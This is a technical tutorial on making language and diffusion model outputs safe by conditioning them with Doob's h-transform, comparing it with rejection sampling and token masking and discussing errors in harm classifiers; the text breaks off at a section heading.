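# Conditioning a generator on safety with Doob's h-transform, and how errors in harm classifiers undermine it

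## Step-by-step generators and what it means to condition them on safety

Language models and diffusion models are the two most widely used kinds of generative AI. A language model writes text one fragment at a time. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image, a video or a molecule through many small corrections. Both make random choices along the way, so the same request can produce a harmless output on one run and a harmful one on the next. Conditioning such a model on safety means sampling from its own range of outputs while leaving out the harmful ones and keeping all the others in their original proportions. Joseph Doob's h-transform, a method known in probability theory since the 1950s, does this exactly. It requires knowing, at every intermediate step, the probability that the finished output will be safe. That probability is almost never available, so practical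 systems estimate it with a trained classifier.

### Generators as Markov chains

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current one. The chain starts at $x_0$ and ends at $x_T$. The transition probabilities $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$, which may differ from step to step, describe the chain completely, and the probability of a whole run is their product. A generator is a pretrained model that works this way, and its finished output $x$ is the last state. The probability $p(x)$ of an output is the total probability of all the runs that end in it.

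In a language model, the state is the text so far, including the prompt. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, define such a model by its next-token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and for every text $u$ and every token $a$ there is a probability that $a$ comes next. The model is a Markov chain because the next token can depend on any earlier part of the text, and the state contains all of it. A special end-of-text token ends the run. Parys and colleagues assume that this token always arrives eventually, which a cap on length guarantees.

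The state of a diffusion model is a noisy sample, for instance a grid of pixel values with random noise on top. The method became prominent with the work of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who set up two Markov chains running in opposite directions. The forward process takes a real image and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of 1,000 steps, until nothing of the image is left. It involves no learning. The reverse process is the generator: it starts from pure noise, and a neural network undoes the noising one step at a time. Because each noising step is small, a Gaussian is a good enough description of each reverse step too, and the network only has to predict its mean. (Ho and colleagues number their steps in the noising direction, so their $x_0$ is the clean image. In the order of generation, $x_0$ is the noise.)

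What the network learns amounts to the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at a given noise level. It is a vector that points in the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) gives the reverse step in a compact form: the next state is a linear function of the current one, plus a score term, plus fresh noise. As the steps become infinitely small, the reverse process turns into a stochastic differential equation. Fu and Wang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, derive it with time running backwards, from noise at $t=1$ to data at $t=0$. Over a short stretch of time $\Delta$ it moves a sample $x_t$ to approximately

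$$x_{t-\Delta} \approx x_t + \Delta\,\big(g_t^2\, s_t(x_t) - f_t\, x_t\big) + \sqrt{\Delta}\; g_t\, \varepsilon ,$$

where $s_t$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The bracket is the drift, the systematic part of the motion, and the last term is the random part. The noise schedule fixes $f_t$ and $g_t$. That leaves the score, $\nabla \log p_t$, as the only unknown.

Nobody can write down the density of all noisy photographs, so the network learns from scores that can be computed from individual clean images. Training shrinks a clean image by a factor $\alpha_t$ and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Given that clean image, the score of the noisy version $x$ is $-(x-\alpha_t x_{\text{clean}})/\sigma_t^2$, which points from $x$ back towards the shrunken clean image. Fu and Wang prove that fitting a network to these targets is equivalent to fitting it to the true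 score, because the two training objectives differ only by a constant.

The two kinds of generator differ in one way that matters for conditioning. Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a token sequence. For diffusion models, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists only bounds and approximations for the probability of an image, because countless noisy paths lead to the same image.

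### The safe set and the conditional law

Sort all the finished outputs a generator could produce into a safe set $S$ and an unsafe set $U$. The base unsafe rate is the probability that the unmodified generator lands in $U$:

$$\delta = P(U) = 1 - P(S).$$

The target of safety conditioning is the conditional law, the generator's output distribution restricted to $S$ and rescaled so that it adds up to one:

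$$p(x \mid S) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in S]}{P(S)} .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[x \in S]$ equals 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last is harmful. Conditioning on safety changes these probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first answer remains twice as likely as the second.

Parys and colleagues use this formula for language models that must produce valid code or data. For diffusion models, *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) contrasts it with methods that penalise violations or reward good behaviour. Those methods generally make violations rarer without ruling them out, whereas a violation has probability zero under the conditional law.

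Safety alone is a weak demand, though. A system that returns the same refusal to every prompt meets it. What the conditional law adds is faithfulness to the original model, and making that precise takes a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

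$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

If a model's output is safe with probability 0.9, the total variation distance between the model and its own law conditioned on safety is 0.1. The KL divergence of the conditional law from the model is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is infinite, because the model sometimes produces unsafe outputs, which have probability zero under the conditional law.

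The same arithmetic holds in general: the conditional law lies at total variation distance $\delta$ from the generator and at KL divergence $\log(1/P(S))$. No sampler that always stays inside $S$ can do better on the second measure. For any such sampler $q$, dividing by $p(x) = P(S)\,p(x \mid S)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \log \frac{1}{P(S)} ,$$

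and the first term on the right vanishes only when $q$ is the conditional law itself. In this sense the conditional law is the smallest change to a generator that makes it perfectly safe. Total variation is useful for imperfect samplers as well. The conditional law gives $U$ probability zero, so a sampler within total variation distance 0.01 of it produces unsafe outputs at most 1% of the time.

Conditioning is the smallest change that makes every output safe, but it can still be a large change when most of the original outputs are unsafe. On a prompt with $\delta = 0.001$, it multiplies the probability of every safe output by 1.001, and no user would notice. With $\delta = 0.95$, the factor is 20. Conditioning removes unsafe outputs without improving the safe ones, so if 1% of the original outputs were garbled but harmless, 20% of the conditioned outputs are.

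### Harm classifiers and the base unsafe rate of real prompts

Someone or something has to determine whether an output is in $S$. A program can check without error whether computer code follows a grammar. To judge whether text might help a poisoner, operators usually use a harm classifier, a model that reads a finished output (often with the prompt) and returns a safe score $c$ between 0 and 1. The operator picks a cut-off and treats every output that scores above it as safe. A finished output is either in $S$ or not, so a score of 0.7 reflects the limits of the classifier rather than any randomness left in the text.

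One such classifier comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier grades the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so the safe score is one minus the grade. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as harmful if its grade is at least 0.75. The paper tests five small, safety-trained open-weight models on 313 of the benchmark's requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

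So a refusal on the first try is poor evidence that $\delta$ is zero. Any stronger conclusion from the larger figures depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have at least one answer flagged in 10,000 draws, even if every answer were harmless. The low count for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the classifier errs less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

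The base unsafe rate also depends on the prompt, so an average over prompts can hide large differences. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the same quantity, which they call elicitation probability. They found many queries with values above zero but below 0.01, and the few queries with the highest values often accounted for much of the risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording of a request could change its rate by several orders of magnitude. They also point out that if a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

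### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to sample from the conditional law is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the unmodified generator until one is in $S$, then returns that one. The probability of returning a particular safe output $x$ on the $k$-th draw is $\delta^{k-1}p(x)$, since the first $k-1$ draws must all be unsafe. Summing over $k$ gives $p(x)/(1-\delta)$, which is the conditional law, so the method is exact.

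Each draw succeeds with probability $P(S)$, so the average number of draws per accepted output is

$$\frac{1}{P(S)} = \frac{1}{1-\delta} .$$

For the prompt with $\delta = 0.001$, the loop takes about 1,001 draws to produce a thousand accepted outputs. For the prompt with $\delta = 0.95$, it takes 20 draws on average to produce one, and about one request in twenty needs 60 or more. With the 1,000-step diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, 20 draws means 20,000 runs of the neural network for one image. Parys and colleagues report that in many structured-output domains, fewer than 1% of a language model's attempts satisfy the constraint, which puts the average above 100 draws. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that no fixed number of draws guarantees success.

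For most everyday prompts, then, rejection sampling is hard to improve on, and a more elaborate method has to justify itself on the prompts where $\delta$ is large. On those prompts, rejection sampling wastes computation because it checks a text only at the end. After a tenth of its steps, a run may be almost certain to finish in $U$, but the loop still generates the other nine tenths. It also has to withhold each text until the last token has passed the check.

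Can one change the steps themselves so that a single run always ends in $S$ and its output still follows the conditional law? Doob's h-transform does this, and for diffusion models the whole correction is one extra term in the drift. Guo and colleagues and *DEFT* (Denker, Didi and colleagues, 2024) both start from this result. But the formula for that term, like the proof that rejection sampling is exact, requires $S$ to be known. A deployed system instead has a harm classifier, which sometimes gives an unsafe output a high safety score, and a guess about how a half-finished output will turn out. The other question is what happens to the guarantee when safety is only estimated.

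## How the h-transform conditions a sampler exactly

In a simple example, a generator makes only two random choices. It first moves to state A with probability 0.9 or state B with probability 0.1. The run then ends safely with probability 0.99 from A and 0.5 from B. In a language model, A could be an opening sentence that answers a question in general terms, and B one that promises step-by-step instructions. Of 1,000 runs, about 900 pass through A and 100 through B, and about 891 and 50 of those, respectively, end safely. The probability of ending safely is therefore $P(S) = 0.941$, and the base unsafe rate is 0.059.

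Rejection sampling keeps the 941 safe runs, of which 891 (94.7%) went through A, compared with 90% of all runs. To produce the same distribution in a single attempt, a sampler has to choose A slightly more often at the first step, before anything unsafe has happened. The size of the increase depends on how likely runs from A and from B are to end safely.

### The h-function and its backward recursion

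The h-function records exactly that. For a generator that runs from $x_0$ to $x_T$, it is the probability, from a given intermediate state, that the finished output will be safe:

$$h_t(x) = P(X_T \in S \mid X_t = x) .$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.99 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.941 at the start.

When the run is over, no uncertainty remains, so $h_T(x)$ is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. One step earlier, $h$ is an average of these final values, weighted by the generator's own transition probabilities. The same holds at every step:

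$$h_t(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, h_{t+1}(x') .$$

This works because of the Markov property, which means that how a run reached $x'$ does not affect how it continues. At the start of the example, the sum is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.941$. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, call these functions value functions, by analogy with decision theory. Here, the value of a state is the chance of reaching the target from it.

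During an unmodified run, $h$ behaves like fair betting odds. It starts at 0.941, moves to 0.99 or 0.5, and ends at 1 or 0, but its average over many runs is 0.941 at every step. Probabilists call such a quantity a martingale.

The recursion involves only sums and products, but it requires a value for every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Some constraints have enough structure to reduce the number of states to a manageable size, but for most kinds of harm we have to use a trained estimate of $h$ instead.

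### The new transition probabilities

The h-transform multiplies each transition probability by $h$ at the new state and divides by $h$ at the old one:

$$p^h(x' \mid x) = p(x' \mid x)\, \frac{h_{t+1}(x')}{h_t(x)} .$$

The transform makes a move more likely if it raises the chance of a safe ending and less likely if it lowers it. Dividing both sides of the backward recursion by $h_t(x)$ shows that the new probabilities sum to one. By Bayes' rule, $p^h(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the original generator moves from $x$ to $x'$, given that the run will end in $S$.

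In the example, the first step now leads to A with probability $0.9 \times 0.99 / 0.941 \approx 0.947$ and to B with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.941 \approx 0.053$. At A, a safe ending gets probability $0.99 \times 1/0.99 = 1$, and an unsafe ending gets 0. The same happens at B. If a state has no safe continuation, its $h$ is 0 and the formula would divide by zero there, but the sampler never enters such a state because every move into it has probability 0.

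What about the probability of a whole run? Multiply the new transition probabilities along a run that starts at $x_0$. Each intermediate value of $h$ appears once above a fraction line and once below, so all of them cancel:

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)\, \frac{h_{t+1}(x_{t+1})}{h_t(x_t)} \;=\; \frac{\mathbf{1}[x_T \in S]}{h_0(x_0)} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t) .$$

The transformed sampler gives probability zero to any run that ends in $U$ and gives every other run its original probability divided by $h_0(x_0)$. With a single starting state, $h_0(x_0)$ is $P(S)$. Safe runs therefore keep their original proportions, and adding up the probabilities of the runs that lead to each output gives the conditional distribution.

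The formula uses only ratios of $h$, so multiplying $h$ by a constant doesn't change the sampler. The cancellation also works for final values other than 0 and 1. If the recursion starts from any non-negative score $c(x)$ for finished outputs, the same steps give a sampler that produces each output $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,c(x)$. The tutorial *Doob's h-Transform and Conditional Markov Chains* (2026) uses this softer version for diffusion models with a reward function.

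The construction requires that the final state determine whether the run was safe. When a condition depends on the history of a process, Coghi and Garrahan enlarge the state to include the relevant history. They study the share of time that a process has spent in each configuration, and the same derivation applies once they add a running record of these shares to the state. A language model's state already contains the whole text, so it doesn't have to be enlarged.

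The method comes from the study of Brownian motion, the continuous random movement of a particle under small pushes from all sides. Doob (1957), in *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, multiplied the transition density of Brownian motion by the ratio of $h$ at the new point to $h$ at the old point, and called the resulting paths h-paths or conditional Brownian paths. According to *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), the original problem was to condition a process on leaving a region through a chosen part of its boundary, at any time. In that problem $h$ depends only on position, but a generator has a fixed last step, so its $h$ also depends on time. *Doob's Lagrangian* (2024) uses the version with a fixed end time to sample a system's possible paths from one given state to another.

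### Why blocking unsafe endings is not enough

A simpler way to make the example safe is to change only the generator's last step, forbidding the unsafe endings and rescaling the probabilities of the safe ones. This sampler also never produces an unsafe output, but it still goes to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, because the first step is unchanged.

Blocking only the last step therefore gets the proportions among safe outputs wrong. The unmodified generator produces a safe output by way of B in 5% of runs. Conditioning on safety raises that to 5.3%, the same proportional increase that every other safe output gets. Blocking raises it to 10%. Blocking multiplies the probability of a state's safe outputs by $1/h$ at that state, which is 1.01 for A and 2 for B, so the largest increases go to the states whose runs most often end unsafely. If only 1% of the runs from B ended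 safely, blocking would make those outputs a hundred times more common. If none did, the sampler would have no permitted move at B.

Two samplers can thus be equally safe but differ in how faithful they are to the generator. The h-transform keeps safe outputs in the same relative proportions as the generator because it weights each first choice by the probability that the continuation will be safe.

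### Diffusion models: an extra drift

For a diffusion model, the same reweighting adds a term to the drift. Let time run from pure noise at $t=0$ to the finished sample at $t=T$. Let $b_t$ be the model's drift, which includes the learned score, and let $g_t$ be the strength of the noise. After a short step of length $\Delta$ from a state $x$, the next state $x'$ is Gaussian with mean $x + \Delta\, b_t(x)$ and variance $\Delta\, g_t^2$ in each coordinate.

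The h-transform multiplies this Gaussian density by $h_{t+\Delta}(x')/h_t(x)$. For a short step, $x'$ is close to $x$, and the logarithm of the ratio is approximately $(x'-x)\cdot\nabla \log h_t(x)$. The exponent of the new density is then

$$-\frac{|x' - x - \Delta\, b_t(x)|^2}{2\Delta\, g_t^2} + (x'-x)\cdot \nabla \log h_t(x) .$$

Completing the square turns this into the exponent of another Gaussian. It has the same variance, and its mean lies further along by $\Delta\, g_t^2\, \nabla \log h_t(x)$. The neglected terms vanish as the steps become infinitely small. So the conditioned process is again a diffusion, with unchanged noise and the drift

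$$b_t(x) + g_t^2\, \nabla \log h_t(x) .$$

The added vector, $g_t^2\,\nabla h_t / h_t$, points in the direction in which the log-probability of a safe ending rises fastest. Where nearly every continuation is safe, $h_t$ is close to 1 and almost flat, so the vector is close to zero. Where $h_t$ is small, dividing by it can make the vector very large.

The backward recursion also has a continuous form. Averaging $h_{t+\Delta}$ over the Gaussian step, expanding to first order in $\Delta$ and setting the result equal to $h_t$ gives

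$$\partial_t h + b_t \cdot \nabla h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_t^2\, \nabla^2 h = 0 , \qquad h_T(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \in S] .$$

This is a heat equation that runs backwards in time. The sharp edge between 1 and 0 at the final time blurs into a smooth slope at earlier times, and that slope gives the steering direction. The equation has one space dimension for each coordinate of the sample, so a 256 by 256 colour image requires 196,608 dimensions, far too many for any numerical solver that works on a grid.

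Guo and colleagues prove that the finished samples of this process follow the conditional law of the pretrained model. Dividing $h_t(X_t)$ by $P(S)$ gives a martingale with average 1, which they use to reweight the original runs. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about changing the probabilities of random paths, converts the reweighting into the extra drift. They first stop the process slightly before $T$, because at $T$ $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 and has no gradient at the jump. They then let the gap shrink to zero, which is valid because the weights never exceed $1/P(S)$.

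Didi, Vargas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in protein design* that Bayes' rule splits $\nabla \log h_t$ into the score of the noisy versions of safe samples minus the score of the noisy versions of all samples. Adding this difference to the model's own score cancels the second term and leaves only the first. If the learned score is accurate, the steered model therefore behaves like one that saw only the safe part of the training data, without any change to the original network.

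### The corrected starting distribution

The cancellation along a run leaves a factor $1/h_0(x_0)$. If the starting state is itself random, this factor differs between starting states, and the starting distribution $p_0$ needs a correction of its own:

$$p_0^h(x_0) = p_0(x_0)\, \frac{h_0(x_0)}{P(S)} .$$

Proposition 3.1 of Guo and colleagues includes this term. To see why it matters, suppose that A and B in the two-choice example are the starting states, drawn with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and that only one step follows. Without the term, the h-transform can change only that step, so it gives the same result as the blocking sampler, with too many outputs from B. Coghi and Garrahan remark that keeping the original starting distribution gives the conditioned path law, which is correct when the start is fixed or $h_0$ is the same at every starting state, but not in general.

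A language model starts from the prompt, which the user has fixed, so the starting distribution needs no correction. Correcting it would also be undesirable, because if A and B were two users' prompts, the second user would be served about half as often.

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so in principle the correction applies, but developers usually leave it out. Guo and colleagues start their algorithms from ordinary noise, and Didi and colleagues state their version of the theorem with the starting distribution unchanged. Denker and colleagues justify the omission for variance-preserving models, which shrink the image as they add noise so that the overall variance stays roughly constant. If the noising process is long enough, the starting noise is almost independent of the finished image, so $h_0$ is nearly constant. They show that the error from omitting the correction, measured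 in total variation distance, shrinks exponentially with the length of the process.

The argument assumes that the generator's output does not depend on its starting noise. Denker and colleagues warn that it does not carry over to flow matching, a related technique for turning noise into data, because the starting noise can still affect the result. Flow matching therefore requires either learning the corrected starting distribution or choosing a noise schedule that removes the dependence.

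### The drift grows without limit near the boundary

The extra drift has an awkward property, which one-dimensional Brownian motion shows clearly. Take a process with no drift of its own and noise strength 1, and call the run safe if it ends above 0. With time $\tau = T - t$ left, the final position is Gaussian with mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau}$. Therefore

$$h_t(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tau}}\right), \qquad \nabla \log h_t(x) = \frac{\varphi(x/\sqrt{\tau})}{\sqrt{\tau}\;\Phi(x/\sqrt{\tau})} ,$$

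where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The extra drift takes these values:

| Time left | At $x=-0.1$ | At $x=0$ | At $x=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 15.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.0001 | 1,010 | 80 | below $10^{-20}$ |

Early in the run, the drift is weak and nearly the same on both sides of the boundary. Near the end, it almost vanishes on the safe side and becomes very large on the unsafe side. The figure of 1,010 is so large because a particle needs a speed of 1,000 to cover a distance of 0.1 in a time of 0.0001. At a fixed distance on the unsafe side, the drift grows without limit, roughly like one over the time left. For their error analysis of general diffusion models, Guo and colleagues assume a bound of the same form, a position-dependent factor divided by $T-t$.

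The conditioned process hardly ever reaches such values. At $x=-0.1$ with time 0.0001 left, a safe ending has probability about $10^{-23}$, and the earlier steps keep almost every run away from there. An imperfect sampler's earlier steps are not guaranteed to do this, so it may reach points where only an extreme push would help.

Adding the h-transform's drift over steps of finite length causes errors even when $h$ is exact. Suppose the process is at $-0.1$ with 0.01 left and takes a single last step. The exact h-transform cuts off the part of the Gaussian below 0 and rescales the rest, so every result is safe. Adding the drift instead shifts the whole Gaussian, moving its mean from $-0.1$ to about 0.05 and leaving its standard deviation at 0.1. This reduces the share below 0 from 84% to 30%, but does not guarantee safety. Making the last step a hundred times shorter confines the problem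 to a strip ten times narrower. Capping the drift to keep the computation stable weakens the push where it is most needed. This problem does not arise in language models, because their steps are already discrete and the exact formula applies to them directly.

The timing of the steering also depends on the process. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* compares Brownian motion with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which adds a pull towards 0 proportional to the distance from 0. Both are conditioned to reach a distant point at time $T$. Brownian motion gets a steady push throughout. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process gets nearly all of its steering in a final stretch whose length does not grow with $T$, and moves almost normally before then, because the pull would undo any earlier push.

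### The smallest change that makes every run safe

Any sampler whose outputs always lie in $S$ has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/P(S))$ from the generator, and the conditional law attains this minimum. The formula for a whole run extends this result from finished outputs to the full sequence of sampling steps.

With a fixed or corrected start, every run that the h-transform can produce has exactly $1/P(S)$ times its probability under the generator. The KL divergence between the two distributions over runs is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is $\log(1/P(S)) = -\log P(S)$. The argument that singled out the conditional law among safe samplers also applies to whole runs, so any other process whose runs all end in $S$ has a larger divergence from the generator. Coghi and Garrahan describe the method as the smallest perturbation that achieves the condition, which is true when the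 size of the perturbation is measured by this KL divergence.

Given the finished output, the sampling steps that led to it have the same distribution under the h-transform as in the unmodified generator. The divergence from the unmodified generator over whole runs is therefore no larger than the divergence over outputs alone, so the h-transform changes the generator no more than the new output distribution requires.

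In the two-choice example, the total is $-\log 0.941 \approx 0.061$, with 0.014 from the changed first choice and 0.046 from the last step. Blocking contributes nothing at the first choice but 0.078 at the last, because it more often has to force a safe ending at B, where half of the original probability was unsafe. The h-transform's small change to the first choice therefore avoids a larger change at the last step.

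For a diffusion model with a fixed start, Girsanov's theorem expresses the same total through the extra drift:

$$\frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E} \int_0^T g_t^2\, |\nabla \log h_t(X_t)|^2\, dt = \log\frac{1}{P(S)} ,$$

with the average taken over conditioned runs. Brownian motion that starts at 0 and has to end above 0 has $P(S) = 1/2$, so the total is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The drift has no upper bound, yet its average cost is modest, because large values occur so rarely. Denker and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. Among all ways of steering, the h-transform minimises the left-hand side minus the average log-likelihood of the desired observation. With a hard safety constraint, that likelihood is 1 inside $S$ and 0 outside, so an unsafe ending carries an infinite penalty.

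### Harms that the definition of safety leaves out

No definition of $S$ covers everything that could go wrong. Let $E$ be any event, such as the appearance of a harm that the operator did not think of. Its probability under the conditional law is

$$P(E \mid S) = \frac{P(E \cap S)}{P(S)} \le \frac{P(E)}{P(S)} .$$

Conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of any event by at most $1/P(S)$. Suppose the operator's definition covers instructions for violence but not defamation, and 0.2% of the original outputs are defamatory. If $P(S) = 0.941$, at most 0.213% of the conditioned outputs are defamatory. The share falls if defamation tends to appear in the same outputs as violence, since conditioning removes those outputs. Conditioning does not otherwise reduce harms that the definition doesn't cover, but when $\delta$ is small it can increase them only slightly.

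Any sampler that is always safe must raise the probability of $S$ from $P(S)$ to 1, so none can have a smaller bound than the h-transform, and many have a larger one. In the two-choice example, blocking doubles the probability of safe outputs reached through B, whereas the h-transform raises no output's probability by more than a factor of 1.063. Blocking would also nearly double the probability of an overlooked harm that occurs mainly in those outputs.

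The bound applies to one output at a time. For an event that depends on many outputs, such as a long series of individually harmless answers that are harmful together, the factors multiply. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 1,000 independent outputs, the bound is $1/0.999^{1000}$, or about 2.7.

The generator's errors can grow in a similar way. A diffusion model only approximates the distribution of its training data, and the h-transform conditions that approximation, including its errors. Guo and colleagues show that if at least a fraction $\rho$ of the data is safe, conditioning both the model and the data on safety increases the total variation distance between them by a factor of at most $3/(2\rho)$. This bound is about 1.6 when 94.1% of the data is safe and 30 when only 5% is.

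## Constraints that a program can check exactly

A program can check some constraints without error, such as whether a date has the right number of digits, whether a request to other software follows a fixed format, or whether an output contains a string the operator wants to keep out, such as a customer's card number. These constraints suit the h-transform best, because the ones and zeros from which the backward recursion starts are all correct. Even so, most systems that enforce such constraints guarantee only that every output obeys them, and do not meet the stronger requirement of sampling from the conditional law.

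### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a program whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. It reads a text one token at a time and uses a table to look up the next state from the current state and the token. It accepts the text if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

An automaton with three states can check that a string of 0s and 1s contains exactly one 1. The states are "no 1 yet", "one 1" and "more than one 1", and only "one 1" is accepting. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 moves the automaton to the next state, if there is one. An automaton can similarly ban a string. Its state records how much of the banned string the latest tokens match, and a complete match puts it in a rejecting state that it never leaves.

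Practical automata are larger. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) uses 21 states for the format of a four-by-four Sudoku grid, about 1,000 for function calls and about 10,000 for database queries. The Sudoku automaton checks the layout and the given digits but not the rules for rows, columns and boxes, which would need an exponentially larger automaton. So a rule that is easy to program can still require an automaton too large to be practical.

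Automata make $h$ easier to compute because many different texts lead to the same state. Suppose a generator picks three digits by tossing a fair coin, and a string is valid if it contains exactly one 1. The chance of a valid ending then depends only on the automaton's state and the number of digits left. Three of the eight possible strings are valid (001, 010 and 100), so $h = 3/8$ at the start. After a first 0, exactly one of the other two digits must be a 1, so $h = 1/2$. After a first 1, both must be 0, so $h = 1/4$. The h-transform therefore begins with 0 with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 / \tfrac38 = 2/3$, and it produces each valid string with probability $1/3$.

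### Token masking and the distortion it causes

The usual way to enforce a format on a language model is token masking. At each step, the system sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid text can follow it, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-digit example to show how masking biases the output. Both first digits can still lead to a valid string, so each is chosen with probability 1/2. Only 00 can follow a 1, so 100 has probability 1/2, while 001 and 010 have 1/4 each. The generator itself produces all three equally often.

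In terms of the h-transform, masking replaces $h$ by 1 wherever $h$ is above zero, so it accounts for whether a valid ending is possible but not for how likely one is. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls the probability of a valid ending "future validity". It proves that masking departs from the conditional law whenever this probability differs between the permitted tokens, and that reweighting the tokens by this probability restores the law exactly. The blocking sampler in the two-choice example was also a case of masking.

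Masking can distort a model's output enormously. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the problem with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. They asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking. The first digit was about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and once it was 0, masking left 00000 as the only way to finish. In their illustrative probabilities, the model would produce 00000 about twice in ten billion runs without masking and in about half of runs with it, whereas conditioning would keep it rare.

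Park and colleagues call $h$ "expected future grammaticality" and estimate it by repeated sampling. Their algorithm starts with masking, which amounts to estimating $h$ as 1 for every prefix that can still be completed. After each sample, it subtracts the probability of the invalid continuations it has found. The estimates never fall below the true $h$ and converge to it as the number of samples grows. A prefix that no sample has reached keeps its initial estimate of 1.

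Masking can also fail to produce a valid output if the text has a length limit. It lets a model keep opening brackets because they can still be closed later, but the model may reach the limit before closing them. Dang, Song and colleagues found that with a limit of 128 tokens, 95.3% to 99.2% of outputs followed the required format, even though their system ran 4 or 16 partial texts in parallel and reweighted them. They raised this to 100% by allowing a token only if some valid completion would fit in the remaining space.

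Their other improvement restores the probabilities by training a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator with a fixed number of internal states, to imitate the language model. There are few enough pairs of its states and the automaton's states that they can compute the simple model's $h$ exactly and use it to steer the language model. This makes generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. The result is still an approximation, because $h$ is computed for the hidden Markov model rather than the language model.

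### Exact sampling within one step

A masked diffusion language model starts with a text in which every position after the prompt is blank, or masked, and it doesn't fill them in from left to right. At each step, a neural network predicts a probability for every token at every masked position. The generator fills in some of these positions and runs the network again on the new text. The partly filled text is the state, so the process is a Markov chain with the same kind of h-function as any other generator.

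Within one step, the network predicts each position independently, so ordinary masking can allow invalid output when the generator fills several positions at once. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so masking allows a decimal point in either position, but independent choices can produce "..", which is invalid.

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by finding the most probable valid text at each step. Dang and Ermon's decoder instead samples a complete text at each step from the network's current predictions, restricted to valid texts. It keeps the tokens at the positions due to be filled and discards the rest.

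The automaton makes this draw possible. Let $p_i(v \mid x)$ be the predicted probability of token $v$ at position $i$, given the current text $x$. At positions that already have a token, that token has probability 1. For a text of length $L$, let $\beta_i(q)$ be the probability that the tokens after position $i$, drawn independently, take the automaton from state $q$ to an accepting state. Then

$$\beta_L(q) = \mathbf{1}[q \text{ is accepting}], \qquad \beta_{i-1}(q) = \sum_v p_i(v \mid x)\, \beta_i(q_v) ,$$

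where $q_v$ is the state that follows $q$ after token $v$. This is the backward recursion for $h$, with positions in the text taking the place of steps in time. Once the decoder has these values, it draws the tokens from left to right, choosing $v$ with probability $p_i(v \mid x)\,\beta_i(q_v)/\beta_{i-1}(q)$. Each step therefore contains a small h-transform of its own, and the draw is exact.

On a benchmark of requests to software functions, Dang and Ermon's decoder raised the accuracy of the diffusion language model Dream-7B from 22.3% without constraints to 69.0%. In a timing test, the fastest version took 4% longer than unconstrained generation. Dang and Ermon do not claim to sample from the conditional law of the whole generator, which they describe as intractable.

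### Why exact steps do not make an exact run

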